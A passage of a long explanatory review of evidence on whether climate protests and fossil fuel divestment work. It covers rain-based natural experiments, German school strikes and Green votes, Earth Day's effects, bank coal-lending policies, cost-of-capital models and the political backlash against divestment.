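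A clear separation between radical and moderate groups is the best-supported condition for a positive radical flank effect. The Austrian experiment tested this condition directly, and the positive results elsewhere came from studies that kept the groups distinct. However, one experiment in one country is limited evidence for a general rule. The evidence that tactics matter more than demands comes from only two experiments, both by the same team.

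A sympathetic audience probably helps too, based on the M25 survey and the German comments, but the results of the American experiments conflict with this. The evidence for a negative effect among hostile audiences comes mainly from readers of *Welt*. None of the experiments found that radicals lowered average support for a separate moderate group, so a large drop in such support seems unlikely, at least in the short term.

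It is much less certain how long any gain lasts. The experiments measured opinions within minutes, and the M25 survey ended ten days after the blockade. Only the German study covered years, and the advantage it found for moderates disappeared over the longer period.

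## Effects on public concern, elections and laws

Field studies use surveys, election results, and politicians' statements and actions to examine the effects of real protests. Unlike the experiments, they can capture the effect of hearing about a movement for months, but the researchers don't control who hears about it.

Comparing places with and without protests can be misleading, because activists tend to organise protests where many people already care. A university town may have both a big climate march and a growing Green vote because its residents were shifting towards the Greens anyway. If researchers compared it with a town that had no march, they would attribute to the march a change that was already under way.

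### Using rain in place of an experiment

Researchers can use rain on the day of a protest to avoid this problem, because rain changes turnout by chance. Suppose 200 towns all hold a climate march on the same Friday. Without a march, the Green vote would have risen by 4 points in the half that are keen on climate action and not at all in the lukewarm half. Suppose also that every 1% of residents who march adds 1 point to the Green vote. Rain falls on half the towns of each kind and halves the turnout at their marches.

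| Towns | Residents who march | Rise in the Green vote |
|---|---|---|
| Keen, dry | 3% | 7 points |
| Keen, wet | 1.5% | 5.5 points |
| Lukewarm, dry | 1% | 1 point |
| Lukewarm, wet | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

A researcher who compared the keen dry towns with the lukewarm dry ones would find 2 points more turnout and 6 points more growth in the Green vote. Each extra point of turnout would seem to add 3 points to the Green vote, three times the true effect. Comparing all the dry towns with all the wet ones gives the true effect of 1 point. In the dry towns, turnout averaged 2% and the Green vote rose by 4 points, compared with 1% and 3 points in the wet towns. Keen towns don't distort this comparison because both groups have the same number of them.

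Comparing wet and dry towns fails if people in the wet towns march again a week later in sunshine, joined by everyone who stayed at home the first time. The Green vote would then rise equally in wet and dry towns, and a researcher who looked only at the first march would conclude that marching has no effect. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) try to avoid this problem in *From Streets to Ballots* by studying a strike held two months before an election, on a date organisers had fixed in advance.

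Rain also tends to cover whole regions, so it could fall mostly on one kind of town. If it had fallen on all the lukewarm towns and none of the keen ones, the comparison would have given 2.6 points for each 1% of marchers, which is nearly as wrong as the estimate that ignores the weather. Rain might also affect votes in other ways, for example if a wet March led to floods that made people worry about the climate.

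Researchers can check for such problems by testing whether rain on days without protests also predicts the outcome, which it should not. Madestam and colleagues tried 627 other dates in their study of the conservative Tea Party protests held in the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain on the day of the protests predicted Republican votes more strongly than rain on almost all of those dates. They also found, as *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) recounts, that members of Congress with large protests in their districts went on to vote more conservatively.

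Klein Teeselink and Melios's study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did badly on the same check. Rain about a month before the protests began predicted the presidential vote nearly as well as rain during them. The researchers suggest that this is partly because wet weeks tend to follow other wet weeks. They may be right, but the result makes it hard to be confident that the protests changed the vote.

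### Worry about the climate in Germany

Brehm and Gruhl used the timing of interviews instead of rain. The German survey they used runs all year, so whether it reached someone before or after a protest was largely a matter of chance. They analyzed 24,535 interviews around the dates of 17 protests from 2016 to 2020 that made the main evening news. Six of the protests were global school strikes. Most of the others were actions against coal by Ende Gelände, a German group that blocks mines and power stations, and two were Extinction Rebellion protests in Berlin.

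Concern was on average 1.2 percentage points higher over the two weeks after a protest. The increase was 1.0 points after school strikes and 1.6 points after civil disobedience, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no group whose concern measurably fell, and among right-leaning people it rose by 3 points.

This is good evidence that civil disobedience doesn't make people care less about the climate. It is weaker evidence about road blocks, because most of these actions took place at coal sites and the data end more than a year before Last Generation began gluing people to roads.

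A rise of 1.2 points is small, but 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015, so there were few people left to persuade. The effect shrank as concern grew, to about 0.8 points when 90% of people were concerned.

Brehm and Gruhl compare their result with earlier research by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that environmental concern rises by 0.5 points after a dry spell and 0.8 points after unusual heat. The Climate Emergency Fund overstates this comparison when it claims that protests have a larger effect than "major" dry spells and heat waves. The weather figures are for conditions one standard deviation from normal, which are not especially rare, so a record heat wave might well have a larger effect. They also measure concern about the environment in general, which rose by only 0.9 points after protests. Protests that make the national news therefore seem to raise environmental concern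 about as much as moderately unusual heat does.

The rise was still detectable four to six weeks later, though not clearly in the two weeks before that. Other events on the day of a protest could have caused some of the rise. On 20 September 2019, for instance, the German government announced a package of climate measures while pupils were on strike. But the estimate stays between 1.0 and 1.6 points when any one protest is left out, so no single coincidence explains the rise.

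Protest also affects how much attention people pay to climate change. Hussain and colleagues found that Americans searched Google for climate change more often after a protest in their area, and that the increase was smaller when it rained. But searches and posts are poor evidence that people have changed their minds. *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives* (Xu, 2026) shows that talk of protest increased around the September 2019 strike partly because different people were posting.

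### School strikes and the Green vote

Europeans elected a new European Parliament in May 2019, ten weeks after the first global school strike. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) notes historically strong results for Green parties in Belgium, Germany, Finland, France and Luxembourg. The German Greens won 20.5% of the vote, almost twice their share in 2014.

António Valentim, a political scientist, tested how much the strikes contributed to the Green vote in Germany. *Research*, his web page describing his papers, calls the method difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in the Green vote in places that had strikes with the change in places that had none. *The Impact of Climate-Based Natural Disasters* (Laffan, Mallock and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research at the London School of Economics, reports that he found a gain of 2 to 2.5 percentage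 points.

The gain was larger where people had been exposed to more strikes, up to 15. The Climate Emergency Fund, citing a 2022 version of the paper, puts the increase at roughly half a point for each extra strike. Valentim thinks protests work by repeatedly exposing voters to the same message.

This pattern may have another cause. The method assumes that, without the strikes, the Green vote would have grown equally in places with more and fewer strikes. But a town with 15 strikes is likely to be younger and more academic than a town with one, and the Greens may have been gaining faster there anyway. If so, towns with more strikes would show larger Green gains even if the strikes had no effect.

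Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, measured participation in climate strikes by where strikers came from instead of where they marched. They listed 3,906 climate protests in Germany in 2019 and used mobile phone data to find unusually high numbers of journeys to the protest locations on the days of the protests. Pupils who took the train from a small town to a march in Berlin counted towards their home county's participation. They then compared participation with the change in each county's Green vote in European, state and federal elections up to September 2021.

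Each row of the table shows the estimated gain for the Greens in a county where participation was one standard deviation higher.

| Method | Gain in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Using rain on 15 March 2019, allowing for links between neighbouring counties | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Using the same rain, standard calculation | 2.34 | −0.15 to 4.83 |

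The Greens averaged 15.4%, so a gain of 0.76 points means about 5% more votes. The 0.5% printed in the paper is apparently a mistake. The 0.76-point gain can't be compared directly with Valentim's estimate, which measures the difference between having strikes and having none.

The rain results are less certain than the result in the first row. One estimate is only just statistically distinguishable from zero and the other isn't, so they suggest that strikes helped the Greens but don't show by how much. They also depend on a strong assumption, that rain on one Friday can explain differences in participation over the rest of the year and in votes as late as 2021.

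The most convincing evidence comes from a poll of 76,563 people. Those living with children under 18 were more likely to say they would switch to the Greens in counties with high strike participation than elsewhere, but people without children at home showed no such link. This pattern suggests that teenagers persuaded their parents, which adult activists can't easily copy. If strikes had merely happened in places that were turning Green anyway, people without children should have been switching too.

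Local newspapers in areas with more strikers also published more about the climate. The extra coverage probably wasn't the main reason for the extra Green votes, because people without children read newspapers too.

All these estimates leave out anything that raised the Green vote across the country. Fabel and colleagues report that the share of Germans naming environmental protection among the most pressing issues rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019. Voters in villages without strikes could still see them on television every week. The strikes' total effect may therefore be much larger than their local effect, but comparisons between German counties can't measure it. The drought of 2018 could also have turned people towards the Greens.

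The protests may have helped the radical right as well as the Greens. Hussain and colleagues used rain on the day of the March 2019 strike to study votes across Europe and found that protests raised support for both. Some voters may have turned to the radical right because they disliked the strikers or their demands. If protests strengthen both sides, a movement could gain allies in parliament without improving its chance of passing a law.

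The effects on behaviour other than voting are less clear. According to *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, ICS-ULisboa's announcement of a seminar Valentim gave in Lisbon, the strikes persuaded voters of the movement's policy positions but didn't lead to other environmentally friendly behaviour. However, using data on rainfall and 10 million car sales, Marini and Nocito (2025) found in *Climate Activism Favors Pro-environmental Consumption* that strikes in Italy led people nearby to buy fewer second-hand cars, and the cars they did buy had lower emissions.

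### Disruptive groups and the Green vote

There is much less evidence on whether road blocks win or lose votes. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) examined Last Generation's protests in Germany, which typically involved about ten people. It compared people interviewed in the two weeks before and after a protest in their area with people interviewed at the same time elsewhere.

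Support for the Greens was 1.3 percentage points higher after a protest, with a margin of error from about −5 to +7 points. Only 13% of people supported the party beforehand, so Last Generation's protests could have reduced its support by a third or increased it by half without the study detecting either change. Of the 619 protests in 2022 and 2023, Streyczek could use only 29, because his survey data stopped in 2022 and he needed protests with no others nearby in the same month.

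Streyczek found that support for the Greens and worry about the climate rose a day or two before the protests, mainly among people who followed the news daily. Last Generation seldom announced its road blocks, so people can't have been reacting to them in advance. He suspects that environmental news both shifted opinion and prompted activists to act.

This could affect any comparison of opinion before and after a protest, but Brehm and Gruhl's result is fairly robust to it. When they left out interviews from up to seven days before each protest, the rise in concern stayed the same or grew.

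Another limitation of Streyczek's method is that it compares one area with another. This matters more for Last Generation than for most groups because it wanted national publicity. A road block in Berlin was on the news in Munich too, so comparing the two cities could miss an effect they shared. Streyczek also cites research by Kountouris and Williams, who found no effect from environmental road blocks in England. So far, field studies give no good reason to think that disruptive groups either harm or help green parties.

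### From speeches to laws

Politicians talk more about the climate when people protest. According to the Climate Emergency Fund, the political scientist Schürmann found that German legislators posted about it more often on Facebook, and raised it more in parliamentary debates, when their districts had more school strikes. Repeated strikes increased the effect. Fabel and colleagues found something similar on Twitter, but mostly among Green members of parliament, who already supported climate action.

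Older American studies differ on whether protest also leads to laws. According to the fund, Olzak and Soule studied the years 1961 to 1990 and found that more environmental protests led to more hearings in Congress but had little effect on the final outcome. Agnone, who covered 1960 to 1998, found that each additional protest reported in the *New York Times* raised the likelihood of environmental legislation by 1.2%, and that protest worked best when public opinion was already favourable.

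The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Agnone counted only protests that a national newspaper reported, the ones legislators were most likely to hear about. The fund objects that studies finding no effect on laws often lump tiny protests together with huge ones.

The fund also cites McAdam and Su's research on the Vietnam War, one of the few studies to separate disruptive protests from large marches. Big demonstrations made Congress vote on the war more often, but didn't make the results more favourable to peace. Disruptive protests, many of which included violence or property damage, were followed by fewer votes, but the results were more favourable to peace.

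Agnone's 1.2% estimate is not a reliable guide to what a protest would achieve now, because politics has changed since the period these studies cover. In the early 1970s, Republicans and Democrats passed major environmental laws together, and factories and car makers bore most of the cost. The parties are far more divided over modern climate laws, which may require people to replace the boilers in their own homes.

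More recently, researchers who studied 25 German cities found that all of them changed how they made policy under pressure from Fridays for Future, and most adopted more ambitious climate policies. The movement achieved less in cities that were already leaders on climate, and in those with poorer and older residents and a stronger far right. One would expect climate policy to be hardest to pass in the latter cities with or without a strike, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change the strikers caused.

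Germany's national climate law also became stricter, mainly because of a court ruling. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* points out that the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021, after the strikes, that the government's climate policy was insufficient. The government responded by moving its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. The strikes may have made the earlier date easier to accept politically, but the judges based their ruling on the constitution.

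Protest's effect on national laws is hard to study because there are so few laws to compare. Fabel and colleagues had results from 960 counties, but Germany has only one federal climate law, and there is no otherwise identical country without school strikes. Laws also take years to pass, and governments, energy prices and the weather change in that time. Even when politicians act quickly, as Britain's Parliament did when it declared a climate emergency in 2019, the cause is hard to identify.

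Emissions are even further removed from protest than laws are. A law has to pass, officials have to enforce it, and companies and households have to respond. A recession or a mild winter can also change emissions more than the law does. In 2021, *Free-Riding for Future* concluded that there was "no solid evidence" that climate protest affected climate policy.

### Earth Day's long shadow

The best evidence of an effect on the physical environment comes from the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. An estimated 20 million Americans took part, according to Notre Dame Magazine. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) compared places that had unusually bad weather that day with places that didn't.

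Ten to twenty years later, people in the places with bad weather were less supportive of the environment, especially if they had been of school age in 1970. The air there contained more carbon monoxide, and babies had a slightly higher risk of congenital abnormalities.

The weather on other days around that date didn't predict birth defects or attitudes in the same way, which makes it more plausible that rain on that one Wednesday had these effects. The findings on birth defects and on the attitudes of people who were young in 1970 are the strongest. The pollution result is weaker because only one of the five pollutants the researchers examined, carbon monoxide, clearly increased.

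The study also can't show how Earth Day had its effect. The major environmental laws of the 1970s applied to the whole country, so they wouldn't have made the dry places cleaner than the wet ones. Perhaps people who took part as children later voted for stricter local rules or drove less. Carbon monoxide comes largely from car exhausts, and a fall in it doesn't mean that carbon dioxide, the main cause of global warming, also fell.

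Earth Day was also hardly a disruptive protest. Many people spent it cleaning rivers or listening to talks at school, and good weather did not mean more angry motorists. If the Earth Day evidence supports any modern tactic, it supports the early school strikes.

A more direct study of carbon dioxide by Muñoz and colleagues, which the Climate Emergency Fund cites, found that American states with more climate protests had lower emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after adjusting for residents' political views. But states with large coal or oil industries have high emissions and many voters whose jobs depend on those industries, which would produce the same pattern even if protest had no effect on emissions.

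### How much the reviews can settle

According to the Commons Library, the Yale review of about 50 studies rates the evidence for effects on public opinion as stronger, on votes and politicians' speeches as moderate, and on policy and emissions as weaker. The Commons Library's own summary, "Climate activism generally works", is worded more confidently than those ratings.

The review also reports that about 25% of the projects environmental protesters targeted were delayed or cancelled, but it gives no comparable rate for projects that nobody protested against. Companies delay and cancel many of those too, so the figure alone doesn't show how much difference the protests made.

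Little evidence remains if we exclude survey experiments and simple correlations and count only natural experiments that measure real outcomes. Apart from the European studies of school strikes, there are about five, all American, and the one on Black Lives Matter fails its own check. In a study of the 2017 Women's March, rain didn't predict turnout, so the researchers used a combination of other weather measures, which leaves more room for a chance result. Wasow's study of the 1960s found that violent protests lost votes.

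The two strongest studies are on the Tea Party and Earth Day. Rain on the day of the Tea Party protests lowered the Republican share of the vote in a later election by about 1.5 percentage points. Journals are more likely to publish striking results. If every published study that found an effect were matched by an unpublished one that found none, the average effect would be half as large as it appears.

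The strict approach provides stronger evidence that protest can change votes at all, because many studies in the Yale review can't separate cause from coincidence. But it is almost no help to a climate group choosing between a march and a road block, because its best cases were large, lawful events across a whole country. The Yale review does cover disruptive groups, but with weaker evidence.

### What happened after 2021

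Hopes that school strikes had changed politics for good were highest after Germany's 2021 election, but the Greens' vote then fell. CESifo's *When Skipping School is a Good Deed* reports that the Greens entered the national government with several key ministries and also shared power in 10 of the 16 states.

| Election in Germany | Green share of the vote |
|---|---|
| European, 2014 | 10.7% |
| Federal, 2017 | 8.9% |
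| European, 2019 | 20.5% |
| Federal, 2021 | 14.8% |
| European, 2024 | 11.9% |
| Federal, 2025 | 11.6% |

In European elections, the party lost almost all it had gained in 2019. In federal elections it kept about half its gain, but it lost its place in government.

One cause was a law the Greens had championed, a 2023 amendment to the Buildings Energy Act to phase out oil and gas heating, which came when energy was already expensive. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* compares state elections in Bavaria and Hesse with those in Lower Saxony, which had voted a year earlier. In the municipalities the amendment affected most, conservative parties gained 6.5 percentage points and the far right gained 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. *Heated Debates on Heating* (2025) also finds that the law helped the right-wing populist party, especially in low-income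 areas.

The strikes may still have been working. Valentim's and Fabel's figures compare places with more and fewer strikes. Even if the party lost votes everywhere, its share in a town with many strikes might have been two points higher than it would have been with fewer. Testing this would require repeating the analysis with the 2024 and 2025 results, because the election data in both studies end in 2021.

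More worryingly, the strikes' success may have caused some of the losses. Strikes helped the Greens into office, the Greens passed a law that cost people money, and voters turned to parties that opposed it. Valentim and two colleagues found that earlier Green electoral success in Germany had led to a similar conservative backlash.

Germany's coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats, which took office in 2025, promised to abolish the heating law but kept the target of climate neutrality by 2045. Governments can keep a distant target much more easily than a rule about boilers, but emissions depend on such rules.

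## Fossil fuel divestment and its financial and political effects

Divestment means selling an industry's shares or bonds, or promising not to hold them, for political or ethical reasons. Climate campaigners took it up because investors can act even when governments won't. Selling shares is lawful and disrupts nobody, but the campaign was based on the radical idea that respectable institutions should treat coal, oil and gas companies as unfit to own.

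### From American campuses to $40 trillion

The divestment campaign began in 2010, when students at a few American universities asked administrators to sell shares in fossil fuel companies, as Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues recount in *The Economic Geography of Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2019). It became widely known in 2012, when Bill McKibben called the industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. 350.org, the climate group he founded, launched a campaign alongside the article. According to The Conversation, the group wanted to "revoke the social license of the fossil fuel industry", meaning the public acceptance that companies rely on. The group also hoped to push down the companies' share prices and restrict their future income.

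The precedent for fossil fuel divestment was the 1980s campaign in which American students pressed their colleges to sell shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. That campaign targeted one government and would be over once apartheid ended, whereas fossil fuel campaigners face a worldwide industry whose products nearly everyone buys.

The South African divestment campaign is also a doubtful precedent for hurting companies financially. Teoh and colleagues found in a 1999 study, cited in Green and Vallee's *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024), that the campaign had a negligible effect on the value of the companies it targeted. If selling shares helped to end apartheid, it probably did so through its political effects.

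Campaigners usually measure their progress by the total assets of institutions that have pledged to divest. The figures below come from Cojoianu and colleagues, CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025), and Stand.earth's *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021) and *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database*. Stand.earth is the campaign group that keeps the list of pledges.

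| Date | Institutions with a pledge | Their total assets |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 1,027 | $8.05 trillion |
| October 2021 | 1,485 | $39.2 trillion |
| November 2025 | 1,667 | $40.76 trillion |
| September 2026 | 1,731 | $40.76 trillion |

The $40 trillion total for fossil fuel divestment covers everything managed by institutions with "some level" of commitment, Stand.earth told CleanTechnica. It does not measure the value of the fossil fuel shares they have sold. If a pension fund manages $100 billion, including $4 billion in fossil fuels, and promises to sell $500 million of coal shares, it adds $100 billion to the total, 200 times what it will sell.

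Harvard University is also on the list. In the year to mid-2023, it had less than 2% of its endowment in private equity funds that specialise in finding and developing fossil fuels, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Resumes Climate Updates After Skipping Report Last Year* (2026).

The total has also nearly stopped growing. In the year to September 2026 the list gained 64 institutions but the dollar figure stayed the same, so either the newcomers are small or nobody has added their assets yet. Universities have gone furthest. Times Higher Education's *Global university fossil fuel divestment ‘nearing tipping point’* (2024) found that almost two-thirds of those in its Impact Rankings said they would divest from carbon-intensive energy companies. But institutional investors still hold more than $6.5 trillion in fossil fuel shares and bonds, according to Urgewald's *Investing in Climate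 Chaos 2026* (2026).

### From selling a share to cancelling a project

When a university sells oil shares, the oil company neither pays nor receives anything. The university gets its money from another investor. Any financial harm to the company has to come indirectly, through its cost of capital, the return that investors demand before they fund it:

1. Investors who object to the company sell their shares.
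2. Other investors already hold as many as they want, so they buy more only at a lower price.
3. At the lower price, the same future profits give buyers a higher return.
4. The company now has to offer that higher return to anyone who funds it.
5. It drops projects that would earn less than this, and grows more slowly.

Suppose a share costs £100 and pays £8 a year indefinitely, a return of 8%. If sellers can find buyers only at £80, the buyers earn 10%. A new oil field with a return of 9% would have been worth drilling before the sale, but not afterwards, because investors could earn more by buying existing shares.

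The argument depends on how far the price falls at the second step. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), Berk and van Binsbergen, two finance professors, argue that it hardly falls at all. They compare a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to hold "dirty" companies, and estimate how much more the dirty companies must then pay for capital than the clean ones:

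extra cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × dirty companies' share of the market × (wealth of those who refuse ÷ wealth of everyone else) × (1 − correlation²)

The market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe investment, has historically been about 6% a year. Dirty companies make up 27% of the American market by the standards of a widely used ethical share index. Funds with social or environmental aims hold about 2% of the money in mutual funds, so each investor still willing to own dirty companies has to hold only slightly more of them.

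The last term measures how easily one group of shares can replace the other. If clean and dirty shares always rose and fell together, the correlation would be 1 and the whole expression would be zero, because investors would swap one for the other without needing a discount. The measured correlation is 0.93. In their presentation of the research, Berk and van Binsbergen put the numbers in:

6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

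The £100 share therefore falls by about 5p, not £20. A £100 million project that had to earn £8 million a year now has to earn £8,004,400, and few companies can forecast an oil field's profits that precisely. The table's first two rows use Berk and van Binsbergen's results, and the last two apply the same approximate formula to larger groups of investors.

| Share of wealth that refuses dirty companies | Extra cost of capital, in percentage points | Extra annual profit needed on a £100 million project |
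|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0044 | £4,400 |
| 33% | 0.106 | £106,000 |
| 50% | 0.22 | £220,000 |
| 80% | 0.88 | £880,000 |

The 33% figure is the highest estimate from the ethical investment industry itself. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divesting investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

A quarter of the stock market may be too broad a stand-in for coal, oil and gas. Fossil fuel companies are a smaller part of the market, which lowers the estimate, but they behave less like the rest of it, which raises the estimate. If they made up 5% of the market and had a correlation of 0.6 with other shares, the formula would give 0.0039 points, slightly less than before.

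Evidence from share prices mostly agrees with the model. When the index added or removed a company between 2002 and 2021, the company's share price moved by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. *Economics and Climate Justice Activism* found no significant damage to fossil fuel share prices around divestment events. According to the Commons Library, however, the Yale review of activism found moderate evidence that climate protests lower the value of carbon-intensive companies, though often only briefly, and stronger financial effects from sustained campaigns against particular companies.

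Campaigners often tell trustees that selling fossil fuel shares won't cost them anything, and they may be right. Cojoianu and colleagues cite a study of American portfolios from 1927 to 2016, in which those without fossil fuel companies did no worse than the market. But if a university can easily replace its oil shares with others, other investors can just as easily swap their shares for the university's, so the sale costs the oil company little too.

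### When banks stop lending to coal

A bank that refuses a loan withholds money a company would otherwise have received. The bank may also be hard to replace, since banks learn about their borrowers over years and a new lender has to begin without that knowledge. Green and Vallee studied coal because coal companies need large sums upfront, borrow heavily and get most of that debt through banks.

Green and Vallee found 82 banks that had published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt finance, a far larger share of the relevant money than the 2% in Berk and van Binsbergen's example. The policies varied widely. The researchers scored each from 0 to 1 by how many kinds of coal financing it would ban at its strictest. Barclays scored 0.93, while the Japanese bank MUFG, which mainly ruled out new coal power stations, scored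 0.14.

Coal companies might have borrowed less even without the policies, so a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show whether the policies mattered. The researchers instead measured each company's exposure to the policies using its banking relationships from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed. For example, one coal company might have arranged 80% of its debt through Barclays and another in the same country 80% through MUFG, with the rest from banks that never adopted a policy. With both policies fully in force, the first company's exposure is 0.74 (80% of 0.93) and the second's is 0.11. If the first company's borrowing then falls further, national coal policy or cheap gas can't easily explain the difference, because both companies faced the same conditions.

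Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher issued about 20% less debt a year. The researchers found no sign that these companies made up the shortfall by borrowing from other banks or selling new shares. After 2015, coal power plants were 41% more likely to close in a given year if their owners' exposure was one standard deviation higher. Before 2015, when the policies weren't in force, exposure didn't predict closures.

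Green and Vallee estimate that the policies avoided about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions by 2022. They call this an upper bound, because other power plants had to replace the lost electricity, and suggest halving it. Without subtracting emissions from those replacement plants, the total would reach 15 gigatons by 2050, out of the 126 gigatons that coal power would have to cut for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

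This is the best evidence that withholding finance can reduce emissions, but it is puzzling that borrowing fell mainly among mining companies, while the plants that closed were power plants. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies could still raise money to move out of coal, which many bank policies allow, and that some owners closed plants because they expected trouble borrowing later. Both are plausible, but neither involves a company simply running out of money. The study tracked coal only through 2021, and world coal production was still growing.

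Coal may not be a good guide to oil and gas. A profitable oil company can pay for new wells out of its earnings, so it needs banks less. In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (2020), Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues compared 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. Where institutions had pledged more assets to divestment, domestic oil and gas companies raised less money from loans, bonds and new shares. The link was stronger in countries with strict environmental policies and weaker in those that heavily subsidise fossil fuels.

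However, banks in countries with many pledges and strict policies lent more to oil and gas companies abroad. *Research Shows Fossil Fuel Divestment Works* (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2021) reports that oil and gas finance kept growing worldwide by more than 8% a year, so its title makes the findings sound better than they are. The researchers also couldn't assign pledges to countries at random, and a country where universities and cities promise to divest may be one where the oil industry already has poor prospects. The data end when the campaign was only a few years old.

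More recent figures also suggest that other lenders fill the gap. The researcher Ameli told DW that total finance for fossil fuels had stayed the same even when some banks cut back, which meant that "someone else stepped in". RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos 2026* reports that the world's largest banks provided $906 billion of this finance in 2025, with twelve of them accounting for nearly 40%. That concentration gives campaigners some hope, because a few strict policies at the biggest lenders could remove a lot of money at once.

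### Could dearer capital make polluters dirtier?

Even if divestment did raise the cost of capital, companies might not become cleaner. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) find that polluting firms become more polluting when their cost of capital rises, while clean firms barely change when theirs falls.

Cleaner production usually costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a cement maker has £100 million to spend. Keeping its old kilns running would bring in £112 million after one year, while a cleaner plant would bring in £120 million after two. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and the higher the cost of capital, the less it is worth.

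| Cost of capital | Value today of the old kilns | Value today of the cleaner plant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | £105.7 million | £106.8 million | Cleaner plant |
| 9% | £102.8 million | £101.0 million | Old kilns |

In a 2024 version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue compare Travelers, an insurer, with Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier that emits about 1,000 times as much per dollar of revenue. Ethical investors tend to prefer Travelers, but an insurer has almost no emissions to cut. Martin Marietta had spent money on making cement more cleanly. If it undid that progress to save cash, its emissions would rise by about a million tons a year, or about 30 times Travelers' total emissions.

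They tested the idea by looking at what happened to many firms when financing conditions changed, for example after share prices had risen across an industry. They also cite research finding that financially distressed oil and gas companies sped up drilling at existing wells, at the expense of longer-term profits.

The comparison is weakened because few of these changes in financing came from ethical investors. A company that knows investors are avoiding it because of its emissions has a reason to cut them that a company in an ordinary slump lacks. Hartzmark and Shue reply that investors have seldom rewarded polluting companies for cutting emissions, since they favour large percentage cuts and so praise clean firms for cuts that are trivial in absolute terms.

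Hartzmark and Shue's results concern emissions per unit of output, but most divestment campaigners want to reduce total emissions. A cement maker can switch to a cleaner process, but a coal mine can only produce less coal. If more expensive capital halves a mining company's output and raises its emissions per ton by 10%, its total emissions still fall by 45%. Green and Vallee found that coal plants' total emissions fell when their owners were more exposed to bank policies. Hartzmark and Shue say that avoiding polluters need not be harmful overall. Their warning applies best to industries such as cement and steel, and it matters little for share sales if Berk and van Binsbergen are right that these hardly change the cost of capital.

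### Stigma and the terms of the debate

Many supporters of divestment never expected it to affect share prices much. In 2013 Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury of Oxford University's Smith School argued that stigma was the greater threat to fossil fuel companies. Nichols reports in *Fossil fuel companies cannot afford to ignore divestment trend* that they thought the damage to reputations could be huge. They also noted that universities and public pension funds, the campaign's usual targets, directly hold rather little fossil fuel debt or equity.

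Stigma could hurt fossil fuel companies through government policy. If politicians find it easier to tax or restrict an industry that churches and universities have disowned, investors will expect lower profits from it, and its shares will fall even though plenty of people are still willing to buy them. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula omits this effect because it holds expected profits constant. *Voice Through Divestment* similarly argues that divestment pledges change what society wants and so increase the risk that fossil fuel companies lose out in a move to clean energy. It cites the spread of net zero commitments as a sign of success, but school strikes, cheaper solar power and the Paris Agreement could also explain them.

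The best-known evidence for a political effect comes from Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who used software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. Divestment spread quickly as a topic, and previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax and a carbon budget (a limit on total future emissions) gained ground. In The Conversation, they describe these results as a positive radical flank effect of McKibben's attack on the fossil fuel industry.

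The argument also changed as it spread. McKibben had made a moral case against the industry, but business publications such as *The Economist* and Bloomberg wrote about "stranded assets", reserves that could lose their value because the world can't burn them and still meet its climate goals. By the end of the period, investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were talking about this risk, which they could do without calling the industry a public enemy.

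Radicalism alone didn't produce this effect. Schifeling and Hoffman found that Naomi Klein, whose book *This Changes Everything* blamed capitalism for climate change, had much less influence on the debate. Her position may have been too far from the mainstream. Or divestment may have given financial journalists something they could write about in financial terms, which opposition to capitalism didn't.

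The articles show that the debate changed, but not how much of the change was due to McKibben. In 2011, a year before his article, the financial think tank Carbon Tracker published its calculation of how much fossil fuel must stay in the ground. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, which gave investors an ordinary financial reason to worry about the value of reserves. Hoffman exaggerates when he says in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists had been writing about cap-and-trade, a system of tradable pollution permits. Congress had fought over a cap-and-trade bill in 2009 and 2010. McKibben probably did a lot to popularise the idea of stranded assets, but Carbon Tracker's earlier work and the fall in oil prices also helped.

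### Backlash and retreat

The campaign got financial firms to talk about climate risk, but this also made them a target. In 2021 Texas passed a law restricting state investment in, and public contracts with, companies that "boycott" fossil fuels. Other Republican-led states followed. The Texas law is in effect a form of divestment too, but it puts more pressure on financial firms because they lose income directly when they lose a state's business.

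A federal court found Texas's fossil fuel "boycotter" law unconstitutional. An appeals court panel then suspended that ruling, and the state resumed enforcing the law, as Pierog reports in *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action* (2026).

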